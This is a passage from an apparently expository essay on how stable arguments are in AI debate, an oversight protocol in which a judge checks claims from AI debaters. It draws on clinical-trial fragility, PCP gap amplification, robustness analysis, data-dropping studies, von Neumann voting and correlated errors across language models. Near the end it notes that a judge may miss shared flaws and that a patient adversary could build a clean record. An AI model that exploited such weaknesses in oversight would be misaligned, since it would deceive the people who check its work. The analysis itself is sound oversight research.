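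Alexander and colleagues object that the figure of 538 refers to a very unusual group. They therefore also estimate that one would have to draw about 30,000 registered voters at random nationwide before the group probably included 538 Floridians who had not voted. The larger number is more informative about random errors, but the smaller one matters for a debate because a dishonest estimator can choose where to place errors.

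### The fragility index of clinical trials

Medical research produces many questions whose answers lie close to a threshold, because journals and doctors often treat a result as established if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment had no effect.

Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014), in *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*, proposed a measure of how close a significant result is to this cut-off. They take the group with fewer events, such as heart attacks, and reclassify patients without an event as having had one, one patient at a time. The fragility index is the number of patients they must reclassify to bring the p-value to 0.05 or above.

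Across 399 trials from five leading medical journals, the median fragility index was 8 and the median sample size was 682 patients. A quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. In 40 trials the index was 0, because the result was no longer significant when recalculated with Fisher's exact test, which the index uses.

One of their examples is LIMIT-2, a trial of intravenous magnesium in 2,316 patients with suspected heart attacks. It found 24% lower mortality (p = 0.04), but three years later a trial with more than 58,000 patients found no benefit. LIMIT-2 had a fragility index of 1, meaning that one more death among the more than 1,000 magnesium patients who survived would have made the result non-significant. The claim "this result is significant" therefore had ρ above 1,000.

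However, the index and ρ measure different things and can rank two trials in opposite orders. Walsh and colleagues compare two hypothetical trials with nearly the same p-value. The last two rows of the table are derived from their figures.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks with the drug | 1 of 100 | 200 of 4,000 |
| Heart attacks with placebo | 9 of 100 | 250 of 4,000 |
| p-value | 0.02 | 0.02 |
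| Fragility index | 1 | 9 |
| ρ for the claim "p is below 0.05" | about 100 | about 450 |

The trial of drug B is sturdier than the trial of drug A by the fragility index but less stable by ρ, because Bob can spread nine errors over about 4,000 patients, which requires less doubt about each patient than spreading one error over about 100. The fragility quotient, the index divided by the number of patients, is closer to what matters in a debate. It is 0.5% for drug A and 0.11% for drug B.

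Critics say that the index mostly restates the p-value. Schröder, Muensterer and Oetzmann von Sochaczewski (2022), in *Paediatric surgical trials, their fragility index, and why to avoid using it*, examined 87 publications and found a median index of 1.5. The correlation between index and p-value was −0.71, where −1 would mean that one always falls as the other rises. They also note that researchers usually plan a trial with just enough patients to detect the smallest effect that matters, so many significant results will be close to the cut-off. Small trials then get a low index even when the effect is large. One of their examples is a trial of an operation on unborn children with a hole in the diaphragm. The risk of death was ten times as high without the operation, but the index was only 3.

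Results from other surveys vary on how strong the relationship is. *The Fragility Index of Randomized Controlled Trials for Preterm Neonates* reports a correlation of −0.857 across 66 trials, while *The fragility index*, a survey of head and neck cancer trials, reports only −0.367. Part of this difference may arise because the cancer survey used a measure that captures only straight-line relationships, whereas the other two used one based on ranks.

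The critics are largely right, since a significant result has a positive index almost by definition, and both numbers measure the distance to the same cut-off. But because the index is a count of patients, it can be compared with the number of patients missing from a trial, and a p-value can't. Walsh and colleagues found that the number of missing patients exceeded the index in 162 of the 306 trials with clear figures on them. In those trials, the unknown outcomes alone could have removed the significance.

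### Promising a margin

Promise problems are a standard way to set awkward cases aside in computer science. *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography* (Even, Selman and Yacobi, 1984) defines a promise problem as a question together with a condition, called the promise. An algorithm solves the problem if it answers correctly whenever the promise holds, and it may give any answer when the promise does not hold.

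Defining what it means to break a code required this idea. An attacker wants a method that works on genuine keys and encrypted messages, and does not care how it handles strings that encryption could not have produced. If the definition also required correct answers about such strings, a code could count as hard to break even though an attacker could read every real message.

The question "Do most of the papers support this drug?" can also be restated as a promise problem: "Given that at least 60% or at most 40% of the papers support this drug, do most of them?" The excluded band between 40% and 60% is the promise gap. The margin is then at least 0.1, so ρ is at most about 6. If the gap only runs from 49% to 51%, ρ can be as high as 51.

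Designers have to set the stakes for the least stable node, so one close vote increases the number of debates needed to train the whole tree. With five levels, a useful training signal takes ρ<sup>d</sup> debates, which is about 7,800 for the wide gap and 345 million for the narrow one.

The drawback of this restatement is that an honest Alice has no guaranteed reward inside the gap. Bob can still stop a dishonest Alice from profiting there, since soundness does not depend on stability. But people often most want answers about the drugs on which the literature is evenly divided.

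Someone also has to establish that the promise holds. If Alice has to prove it in the debate, she faces a new threshold. When 70% of the papers support the drug, the claim that most do has ρ = 3.5, but the claim that at least 60% do has ρ = 7. When 61% support it, ρ is about 5.5 for the first claim and 61 for the second. Estimating the share from a random sample of papers doesn't help much either, because knowing that the share is at least 60% already answers the original question.

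Checking a promise can be harder than answering the question. An example from Even and colleagues uses two logical formulas. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. The promise is that exactly one of the two formulas is satisfiable, and the question is whether it is the first. If the promise holds, either answer has a short proof: a choice of values that makes the first formula true, or one that makes the second true. But confirming the promise also requires showing that no choice works for the other formula, and no general method is known for proving that briefly.

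The most useful promises therefore come from knowing how a question arose. A genuine encryption key satisfies the promise because its owner generated it by a known procedure. Developers can similarly build a margin into training questions they write themselves, but not into questions that users bring.

### How the PCP theorem creates a gap

Mathematical techniques can add a promise gap to formal proofs that lack one. Suppose someone claims to have coloured a map with a million borders using only three colours, so that no neighbouring countries match. If no such colouring exists, the best attempt may still fail at only one border, and a random check would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. The claim is an AND of a million subclaims, with ρ = 1,000,000.

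The PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs") shows that one can rewrite any such problem so that a false claim fails in many places. Dinur (2007), in *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification*, proves this by repeatedly doubling the smallest share of constraints that any attempted solution violates, until it reaches a fixed constant. In the map example, this share may start at one in a million. Each doubling enlarges the problem by only a constant factor.

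A round has two main steps. First, each country's entry in the new problem lists colours for that country and all the others within a few border crossings of it. Each new constraint compares two of these lists and checks the borders on a route between the two countries, so one bad border now affects every constraint whose route crosses it. This requires a map whose connections spread widely, so she first adds some. The lists make the entries long, so the second step replaces them with short ones, which loses part of the gain.

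*Proof of PCP Theorem* (Rao, 2012) states a strong form of the theorem for formulas whose clauses each have three variables. If the original formula is satisfiable, some assignment satisfies every clause of the rewritten formula, and if it is not, no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of them. A checker who reads one random clause therefore catches a false solution about one time in eight, and one who reads 35 random clauses catches it about 99% of the time.

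In the debate condition, a true claim has f = 1, and the threshold can be just above 7/8 because no false claim exceeds it. So ρ is about 8, however long the original proof was. The rewriting ensures that no formula falls inside the gap, so no one has to establish a promise separately.

This would seem to remove the problem of unstable proofs, but the prover has to be able to answer the new subclaims. Irving made this point in his reply to Barnes, using a related encoding based on polynomials. A small example shows the difficulty. Take a table with four entries, a, b, c and d, for the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Exactly one polynomial in two variables, with neither variable squared, has these values at these inputs. At the point (2,3) its value is

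2a − 3b − 4c + 6d.

Every entry affects this value, so a mistake in any one of them shows up there. The same is true at most other points, which is how the encoding spreads a flaw. But to calculate the value, Alice must in general know the whole table. With 100 variables, the table has 2<sup>100</sup> entries. She cannot add them all up, even if she can look up any single entry immediately, so the encoded argument, though stable, is not A-provable.

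If Alice has written out a complete proof of manageable length, she can compute an encoding of it. But recursive debate is supposed to spare her from writing out the full argument, and a checker such as Lean can verify a complete formal proof directly. The encoding also requires every step to be an exact constraint, which is rarely possible for judgments about medical evidence or the forces on an iceberg.

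### Do errors near a threshold matter?

If debate fails on close questions, the harm is arguably small when the stakes change smoothly across the threshold, because the wrong answer is then nearly as good as the right one. Suppose 50.5% of patients do better on one painkiller and the rest do better on another. If a doctor gives 1,000 patients the second painkiller instead of the first, 495 of them get the drug that works better for them, instead of 505.

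Suppose the loss from a wrong answer is k times the margin. A debate that works for every margin of 0.1 or more limits the loss on a question to 0.1k, and one that works down to 0.01 limits it to 0.01k. With five levels, this tenfold improvement requires about 44,000 times as many debates. When the loss shrinks smoothly with the margin, it is usually better to accept the larger minimum margin.

Developers could also let the acceptable answers overlap. Alice could defend either "more than 45% of the papers support the drug" or "less than 55% do". At least one of these claims is always true by a margin of at least 0.05, and if she chooses the safer one, ρ is at most 10. No one then has to promise anything about the true share. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers questions with a single correct answer, so someone would have to extend the proof to cover this kind of debate.

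The argument fails when the stakes jump at the threshold. In Florida in 2000, a few hundred votes decided who held the presidency for four years. A bridge slightly too weak for its load may collapse completely. Safety rules that require extra precautions once an AI system passes a capability threshold also create a jump.

Some jumps exist only by convention. Results with p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 provide almost the same evidence. A regulator who treats them very differently could instead ask for another trial in both cases. There is no such compromise for an election or a bridge.

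Close questions can also do harm during training, even if their answers matter little, because Bob can use the same trick on them as on the program with a hundred functions. In a one-level debate set for ρ = 6, an honest Alice loses about 0.12 to this trick when 51 of 100 papers support her claim, while she is guaranteed only about 0.03 on a suitable question. She can defend herself by saying "about right", which is easier here than on most unsuitable questions because her own count shows her that the vote is close.

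## How stable are the conclusions of empirical science?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small wherever people settle a question by weighing many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and law. The only support they give is their hypothetical example of the literature on a drug. But philosophers and statisticians have long studied how well real findings hold up when part of the evidence is wrong, and their work supports this expectation for some kinds of finding but not others.

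### When different methods agree

Scientists tend to trust a result more if they can reach it in several ways. Philosophers call the search for such results robustness analysis. The population biologist Richard Levins proposed it for mathematical models in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Every model of an ecosystem simplifies, so a biologist cannot tell from one model whether a prediction comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins suggested building several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all yield the same result, it probably comes from the shared assumption.

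The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to measurements and experiments. Schupbach (2018) repeats his calculation in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*. If n methods agree and each independently has probability p of being misleading, the probability that all of them are misleading is p<sup>n</sup>. With five methods and p = 0.3, that is about 0.2%.

The standard example is the physicist Jean Perrin's case for the existence of atoms, which some scientists still doubted in the early 1900s. In 1913, Perrin compared thirteen ways of determining Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance. The methods used phenomena as different as the viscosity of gases, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay, yet all gave values between about 6 and 7.5 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The modern value is 6.02 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Even if each method had a 50% chance of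 being misleading, all thirteen would be misleading only once in 8,192 cases if they were independent.

Perrin's argument is also very stable in the sense of the debate condition. Since the thirteen methods agree, the shared value is right if any one of them is right, so the argument is an OR with ρ = 1. If Alice required most of them to be right, ρ would be 13/7, or about 1.9. Under the OR rule, Bob must give every method a probability of 0 to reject the value completely, even if he supposes that one hidden flaw affects them all.

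### Is agreement among models evidence?

Perrin's methods were all measurements, whereas agreement among models adds no new observation. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to Levins on these grounds in 1993. *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2005) sets out their argument. A biologist may know that at least one of the models is true, know that all of them are false, or not know either way. A shared result is guaranteed to be true only if at least one model is. But Levins wanted to use the method on idealised models, which are all false, and Orzack and Sober held that agreement among those is no evidence at all. *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft 2010) also quotes their complaint that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition".

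Levins replied that biologists use observation when they choose the shared assumption and again when they test the predictions. Weisberg applies this to models of predators and prey. In the simplest model, the average number of predators per prey animal is proportional to the prey's growth rate divided by the predators' death rate. A pesticide that kills both species lowers the growth rate and raises the death rate, so prey become more common relative to predators. This result, called the Volterra principle, still holds after modellers add a limit on the prey population or on how much a predator can eat. But the simplest model's regular population cycles disappear when modellers add just the limit on the prey population.

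Weisberg describes robustness analysis in four steps. The modeller finds a result common to many models, identifies the structure that produces it, translates both into a claim about real populations, and checks which further changes stop the structure from producing the result. The claim is conditional: if a population has this structure, and nothing else interferes, a pesticide will favour the prey. Weisberg thinks earlier evidence that such equations can describe real populations supports the claim, and agreement among the models only helps to find it. This concedes much of the objection, since someone still has to find out whether a given population has the structure.

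McLoone, Orzack and Sober renewed the objection in 2025. Lehtinen responded in 2026 that agreement among models can give a result empirical support by strengthening its indirect links to existing evidence, although agreement alone doesn't make the result highly probable.

In a debate, Alice therefore shouldn't treat agreeing models as separate measurements. Suppose she cites fourteen models that all rely on one assumption. A unanimous vote among them has ρ = 2, but the conclusion also needs the assumption to be true. If she adds the assumption as a subclaim, the node is an AND of the vote and the assumption, with ρ = 2 + 1 = 3. That is still small, but Bob can now doubt the assumption directly, and Alice must be able to defend it with evidence from outside the models.

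### Methods that rule out rival explanations

Schupbach rejects the idea that good methods have to be independent. His main example begins in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from one plant jiggling in water. Brown then saw the same motion in the pollen of other plants, and later in powdered minerals. These experiments were nearly identical, so they shared most of their possible sources of error. They were still worth doing because they ruled out different explanations. The tests on other pollen showed that the motion did not depend on the unusual shape of the first plant's grains, and the tests on minerals showed that it did not come from a vital force in living matter.

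On Schupbach's account, a new method adds support if the favoured explanation predicts that the result will appear again, while a rival not yet ruled out predicts that it will not. A new model can also do this by dropping one unrealistic assumption, because if the result remains, that assumption did not produce it. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) argues that the account has limits when applied to models.

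Schupbach's kind of argument differs from Wimsatt's in logical form, which affects its stability. If Alice argues that Brownian motion comes from the liquid because her experiments have eliminated every other explanation, every elimination has to be correct, so her argument is an AND. With ten rival explanations, it has ρ = 10. Repeating each experiment does not help, because Bob can suppose that all the experiments against one rival share a flaw. She does better with an experiment that eliminates several rivals at once. For example, observing that mineral particles also jiggle rules out grain shape, a sexual drive in pollen and a vital force, so one subclaim can replace three.

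### Why varied evidence is not always stronger

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that two different instruments do not always support a hypothesis better than one instrument used twice, though scientists usually assume they do. In their model, an instrument either always reports correctly or reports at random.

Suppose an instrument is reliable with probability 0.2, and an unreliable one reports "positive" 20% of the time, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The table shows the probability of two positive reports if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. In the last row, an unreliable instrument is instead biased and always repeats its first answer.

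| Source of the two positive reports | Probability if the hypothesis is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instrument used twice | 0.232 | 0.032 | 7.25 |
| Two separate instruments | 0.130 | 0.026 | 5.06 |
| One instrument used twice, biased if unreliable | 0.360 | 0.160 | 2.25 |

Two positive reports from one instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 88%, while one positive report from each of two separate instruments raises it to 84%. An unreliable instrument rarely gives two positive reports by chance, so the second report is strong evidence that the instrument is reliable, which makes the first report more credible. In general, two reports from one instrument are stronger evidence if 2a + u/(1 − u) is less than 1, where u is the probability that an instrument is reliable and a is the probability that an unreliable one gives a positive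 report.

The advantage disappears if unreliable instruments are biased, because repeating the measurement then adds nothing. Bias is arguably the more realistic assumption, since a miscalibrated scale gives nearly the same wrong reading each time. Even so, making partly dependent sources more independent does not always strengthen the evidence.

### One dataset, many analysts

Scientists can also disagree about what a single set of data shows. In 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. In 2020, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues had 70 teams test nine hypotheses on the same brain scans. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way, and on average, about a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority on each hypothesis.

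The organisers of such projects may have picked questions on which disagreement was likely. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. For one claim from each study, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the original data in the way they thought best. The 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses.

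Of these reanalyses, 74% supported the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. The analysts unanimously supported the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and a majority did for 80. If each analyst had independently supported the original conclusion with probability 0.74, all five would have done so for only about 22 claims. The disagreement is therefore concentrated in some of the claims.

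If a claim counts as true when most of its five analysts support it, ρ is 5/3 for a unanimous verdict, 2 for four out of five and 3 for three out of five. By this measure, most of the claims are quite stable. But if a claim counted as true only when every reasonable analysis supported it, ρ would be 5 for a unanimous verdict, and two-thirds of the claims would not count as true.

The size of an effect was much less stable than its direction. Aczel and colleagues measured size in standard deviations and counted two results as the same if they differed by at most 0.05. Only 34% of the reanalyses came that close to the original result, and all the reanalyses of a study did so in only 5 of 95 studies. The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43 in the original reports.

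Nearly half of the conclusions from experiments had unanimous support, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies. In an experiment, researchers control more of the conditions and have fewer decisions to make afterwards. Agreement was not noticeably higher for larger samples or among analysts who rated themselves as more expert.

These figures may be too optimistic, because the analysts had read the original papers and the project left out studies whose results nobody could reproduce from the data. On the other hand, some analysts may have looked for a different answer to report something new. Some may also have answered slightly different questions, since a short verbal claim often leaves open what to measure. Debaters would face the same ambiguity, so Alice would have to settle what a claim means before arguing that the data support it.

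### Dropping a few observations

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, kept the analysis fixed and asked how few observations must be removed to reverse a finding. Testing every subset is not feasible. A dataset of 400 observations contains more than a billion sets of four, and at one second per analysis, checking them all would take over 33 years.

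To test whether a finding depends on a few observations, researchers estimate how much the result would change if each observation counted slightly less. They then remove the most influential observations and rerun the analysis. A reversal shows that the finding is fragile, but if the finding holds, removing a different small set might still reverse it. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) presents a search method that can handle millions of observations.

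The table gives some of their results for three well-known bodies of economic research: a lottery for public health insurance (Medicaid) in Oregon, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor households, and seven trials of small loans in seven countries. All the findings were statistically significant in the full data.

| Finding | Observations to drop to reverse its direction | Observations to drop to remove its significance |
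|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers raised the consumption of poor households | 697 (6.6%) | 435 (4.1%) |
| They also raised the consumption of households nearby that were not poor | 30 (0.7%) | 3 (0.07%) |
| Medicaid made people more likely to rate their health as good | 275 (1.2%) | 162 (0.7%) |
| Medicaid gave people more days on which poor health did not limit them | 73 (0.3%) | 10 (0.05%) |
| Small loans raised profits among businesses that made one | 74 (0.2%) | 9 (0.03%) |

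In the Mexican loan trial, the estimated effect on profits was negative but not significant. Removing one of its 16,561 households made the estimate positive, and removing fifteen made it significantly positive.

Such fragility arises when an effect is small compared with the variation between observations, even if the data are good and the statistical model is correct. If the data follow a bell curve, dropping the most influential 1% shifts an average by about 0.027 standard deviations, so an average only 0.02 standard deviations above zero will change sign. This happens even with a million observations, when the average would be 20 standard errors from zero and statisticians would consider the evidence overwhelming. A larger sample shrinks the standard error but not the shift caused by removing a fixed percentage of the data.

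Removing extreme values doesn't reliably make findings more stable either. In the Mexican cash study, the original researchers had already excluded households with very high consumption, all from the non-poor group, yet the findings for that group were still fragile.

Findings of "no significant effect" are especially easy to overturn by removing data. In a large enough sample, dropping any fixed percentage of the data can make such a finding significant. In the Indian loan trial, removing one household out of about 6,800 made the result significant.

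In every dataset, some observations influence the result more than others, so fragility alone doesn't show that a finding is wrong. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) provides a statistical test of whether a set of observations has more influence than random sampling would normally produce. Broderick and colleagues advise readers to treat fragile findings as less likely to apply to other populations, but not to discard them.

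### Leave-one-out checks

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, usually by averaging them. Researchers often check whether its conclusion changes when they leave out any single study. A conclusion can pass this check and still change when they leave out a few studies together.

Suppose ten equally large trials test a painkiller, each with a standard error of 1.5 points. Two show a 10-point reduction in pain, and eight show none. The average reduction is 2 points, which is highly significant. Removing one of the two favourable trials lowers the average to 1.1 points, still 2.2 standard errors above zero, so the conclusion survives the removal of any single trial. Removing both lowers it to exactly zero. Each favourable trial looks dispensable only because the other is still included. If the same laboratory ran both with the same faulty questionnaire, the whole finding could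 be an error.

Ten trials have only about a thousand subsets, so researchers can easily check them all. But a check that removes whole trials would miss a conclusion's dependence on a few participants within them. In the pooled analysis of small loans, removing nine of about 35,000 households was enough to eliminate statistical significance.

Arguments that pass the check can also have very different values of ρ. The painkiller argument has ρ = 1, because Bob must be wrong about both favourable trials to overturn it, so Alice can win the debate by defending either one. If a drug counts as effective when most trials favour it, and 52 of 101 do, the majority survives the removal of any single trial. But two errors among the 52 would overturn it, so ρ = 26.

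### From datasets to arguments

The number of observations that decide a finding does not determine ρ. As with the fragility index, the two measures can even rank findings in opposite orders. In each of two imaginary studies, 1,000 households received loans and gained $50,000 in total. For each household, the argument has one subclaim that its record belongs in the data.

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
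| Gains | One household gained $60,000, and 500 others gained $200 each | 500 households gained $1,000 each |
| Total losses of the remaining households | $110,000 | $450,000 |
| Households to drop to reverse the result | 1 | 51 |
| ρ | about 3 | about 10 |

One household decides study A, which makes it look far more fragile than study B but also limits where Bob can put his doubt. He can blame either the one large record or at least 251 of the smaller gains, and he cannot spread his errors much more thinly than that. In study B, he can blame any 51 of the 500 households that gained, so he needs to doubt each of the 500 by only about 10%.

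When no single household has much influence, ρ is about equal to the total gains divided by the net gain. For data that follow a bell curve, ρ is about 20 if the average is 0.02 standard deviations above zero, 2.5 if it is 0.2, and 1.1 if it is a full standard deviation. These values assume that a false subclaim removes a household from the data. If a false subclaim could instead mean that the recorded gain is wrong by any amount, one false record could reverse any average, and ρ would be 1,000.

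Brown-Cohen and colleagues' expectation thus seems most plausible for effects that are large compared with the variation between cases, particularly if they were found in experiments or by several methods with different weaknesses. It seems more plausible for the direction of an effect than for its exact size. Small average effects on something as variable as business profits, claims that an effect is not significant, and observational findings that depend on the choice of analysis are all likely to be unstable.

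Even a stable literature can rest on unstable studies. In a debate about a drug, the vote among studies may have ρ = 4, while the argument from individual patients that one study is sound has ρ = 20. The less stable node determines the stakes, so an honest Alice's guaranteed payoff over two levels falls from 1/64 to 1/8,000. She can avoid this by supporting the study another way, such as with a large independent replication. The many-analyst and data-dropping studies examined findings as published, so they did not test whether debaters can find such support.

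## Can more evidence make an unstable argument stable?

Extra evidence makes a conclusion more reliable if the errors in the evidence are independent. But it does not lower ρ if the conclusion still needs all its parts to be true.

The idea of fixing a fragile chain with extra evidence comes from early computing, when engineers ran long calculations on parts that often failed. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann proposed running several copies of each part and taking a majority vote. If a part gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, eleven independent copies give a wrong majority about 0.03% of the time, because at least six of them must be wrong at once.

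### Von Neumann's voting method

Von Neumann's basic component (his lectures appeared in print in 1956) receives three signals and passes on whichever value the majority has. Suppose each incoming signal is wrong with probability e, and the component itself malfunctions with probability g. In general, the output can then be wrong with probability up to g + 3e, so errors grow at every step of a long calculation. But if all three signals should be the same and their errors are independent, the output is wrong with probability at most

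g + (1 − 2g)(3e² − 2e³).

For e = 5% and g = 1%, this is 1.7%, compared with 16% for the general limit.

Voting can hold errors down only if g is below 1/6, since otherwise the voting components add more errors than they remove. To protect a whole calculation, von Neumann made three copies of the network at every step and took a vote on their outputs. His proof works only if g is below 0.73%, because the components that do the computing combine different signals, and their errors add up. The number of components also triples with each step, so a calculation with 160 steps would need about 10<sup>76</sup> times as many components.

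His more practical design sends each signal along a bundle of lines and regularly takes a vote so that nearly all the lines agree again. It shuffles the lines at random before each vote, because lines that branch off from the same line have identical errors and a vote among them would correct nothing. Even with this design, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes and a failure in one of every 200 operations would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors.

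### The theorem of June 2025

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues used a simplified version of von Neumann's method to show that some problems have stable arguments. Under their Definition 8.1, a problem is s-supported if every elementary fact in its proof has s separate pieces of evidence bearing on it. Whatever the other pieces indicate, each piece must be right with probability above 1 − ε/(4n), where n is the length of the problem statement.

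Theorem 8.3 states that if a problem has enough evidence of this kind, voting turns it into a problem with a stable decomposition. This uses the old definition of stable, which required ρ to be below 1 and limited Bob's conditional probabilities. The proof starts with a tree of ANDs that checks every step. It replaces each input of an AND with a majority vote among κ copies of the calculation below, each using fresh evidence. If Bob's probabilities are always within ε of the truth, even after he learns the earlier answers, he is wrong about each item with probability below 3ε/2. With enough copies, each vote fails with probability at most ε/(2w), where w is the number of votes that the AND combines, so the AND fails with probability at most ε/2.

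This takes a great deal of evidence. If the problem and its proof are both 512,000 bits long, ε = 0.1, and the constants the theorem leaves open all equal 1, then each AND combines 80 votes, each among 33 items. That makes 2,640 subclaims per claim, and Bob's size grows exponentially with that number. Each step of the proof needs about 1,100 independent pieces of evidence, each of which may be wrong at most once in 20 million cases. The votes are there to absorb Bob's errors, since evidence this good hardly needs a vote to correct its own.

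The version of July 2026 no longer contains s-supported problems or Theorem 8.3. The corrected definition suggests why.

### Why votes don't lower ρ

Suppose Alice's conclusion needs ten parts to be true, and all ten are. To strengthen her argument, she collects eleven true items of evidence for each part and counts the part as true if most of its items are.

Bob can suppose that exactly one of the ten votes has gone wrong, with each equally likely, and that six of its eleven items, chosen at random, are false. He then rejects the conclusion completely while doubting each item by only 1/10 × 6/11, or about 5.5%. Without the votes, he would have had to doubt each part by 10%.

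| | Ten parts, one item each | Ten parts, eleven items each |
|---|---|---|
| Items of evidence | 10 | 110 |
| Chance of a wrong conclusion if errors of 10% are independent | 65% | 0.3% |
| ρ | 10 | 18.3 |
| Error per item that can make the conclusion certainly wrong | 10% | 5.5% |

The votes make the conclusion about 200 times more reliable against independent errors and almost twice as fragile against Bob. In general, replacing each part of a w-way AND with a vote among κ true items changes ρ from w to

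w × 2κ/(κ + 1),

which approaches 2w as the votes get larger.

The old definition did not count this Bob, because once he learns that one item is false, he gives every remaining item in that vote a 50% probability of being false.

No other way of supporting the parts separately would do better. If the parts rest on different evidence, their ρ values add, as with the regulator's votes on efficacy and safety. Each value is at least 1, so the sum is at least w, however much evidence Alice collects.

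A second complete argument doesn't help much either. If Alice has two separate proofs of ten steps each, Bob can suppose that one step in each is wrong at the same time, and ρ is still 10. When either of two arguments is enough, ρ equals the smaller of their values, so a second argument helps only if it is more stable than the first.

### Conclusions that can survive some false parts

ρ is lower when an inference does not need every part. Suppose a hospital has ten working backup generators and Alice claims that it can get through a power cut. If the hospital needs all ten, ρ is 10. If it needs only seven, Bob has to suppose that four have failed, and ρ falls to 10/4 = 2.5. If it had twenty generators and still needed seven, Bob would have to suppose that fourteen had failed, and ρ would be 20/14, or about 1.4.

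Testing each generator eleven times and taking a majority vote would instead raise ρ from 2.5 to about 4.6, because Bob would need to misjudge only six tests on each of four generators, or 24 of the 110 tests.

Adding generators increases the share of the evidence that has to be wrong before the conclusion fails, whereas adding tests of each generator reduces it. But Alice can only use an inference like this when the thing she is arguing about has redundancy, as a hospital with spare generators may. Mathematical proofs usually don't, because they depend on every step.

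Sometimes she can defend a weaker conclusion instead. Suppose none of a program's 100 functions has a bug and the program handles all of 1,000 test inputs correctly. The claim that it has no bugs has ρ = 100, the claim that it handles more than 90% of the inputs correctly has ρ = 10, and the claim that it handles more than half of them correctly has ρ = 2. The weaker claims may be enough for a photo editor but not for the software that controls an aircraft.

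### Evidence with a shared flaw

Pieces of real evidence can also share a flaw. If eleven tests of a function all come from one specification, and that specification is misread 10% of the time, then each test is wrong 10% of the time, and so is the majority. With independent tests that were each wrong 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong only 0.03% of the time. Adding a thousand more tests from the same specification would not reduce the majority's 10% error rate.

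A 2026 note on the online forum LessWrong, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, works out how such shared blind spots affect Theorem 8.3. Its author says no specialist in debate has checked it. Most of the mathematics is standard and correct.

Suppose the errors of any two votes have correlation c. The average of κ such votes then varies as much as the average of

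κ / (1 + (κ − 1)c)

independent votes. This effective number of votes can never exceed 1/c. With a correlation of 0.01, a hundred votes are worth about 50 independent ones, a thousand are worth about 91, and no number of votes is worth more than 100.

The note also gives a ceiling on how often the majority can be wrong, based on Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can lie far above its average. If each vote is wrong with probability e, below one half, and there are very many votes, the ceiling is

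c·e(1 − e) / (c·e(1 − e) + (½ − e)²).

The table shows the highest possible error rate of the majority when each vote is wrong 10% of the time.

| Correlation between two votes | Limit on the effective number of votes | How often a very large majority can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | almost never |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.3% |
| 0.44 | 2.3 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% |

The effective number of votes can be misleading because it describes how much the average varies and is a poor guide to rare cases in which many votes fail together. At a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is at most ten. With eleven independent votes, the majority vote is wrong only 0.03% of the time, but with correlated votes it may be wrong more than a hundred times as often.

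The note wrongly presents a blind spot that makes every vote wrong as the worst case at any level of correlation. With an error rate of 10%, such a flaw can occur only 10% of the time, but a flaw that makes just over half of the votes wrong can make the majority wrong almost 20% of the time. This is why a unanimous vote has a ρ of about 2. Cantelli's formula is also too pessimistic for strong correlations, giving 36% at c = 1 instead of the true 10%.

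A judge who checks single items cannot detect a shared flaw, because each item's error rate is the same whether or not the flaw is shared. Checking pairs from the same vote can reveal it. Two independent items with error rates of 10% are both wrong 1% of the time, while two items with the same blind spot are both wrong 10% of the time. But if errors are as rare as Theorem 8.3 required, the judge might have to check millions of pairs to find one. The note suggests estimating the correlation from past debates and distrusting a vote when the upper bound on the correlation is too high, though it acknowledges that a patient adversary could first build a clean record.

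### How often language models make the same mistakes

In AI debates, language models would supply much of the evidence, so the value of voting depends on how similar their mistakes are. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 missed the same 160 questions. If each model had independently missed even half of the questions, the expected number missed by all 37 would have been practically zero.

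The models often agreed on the wrong answer too. Each question had nine wrong options, so if the models had guessed at random, about 8 of the 37 would have chosen the most popular one. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 did. Some of this agreement came from flaws in the test, so the models' shared answer was not always a real mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This happens substantially more often if the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. Better models make each vote more reliable, but they may make additional votes less useful. Using models from several developers should help somewhat. Neither study gives a value of c for the yes-or-no subclaims of a debate, because both mainly measured how often models chose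 the same wrong option.

### A million steps without a mistake

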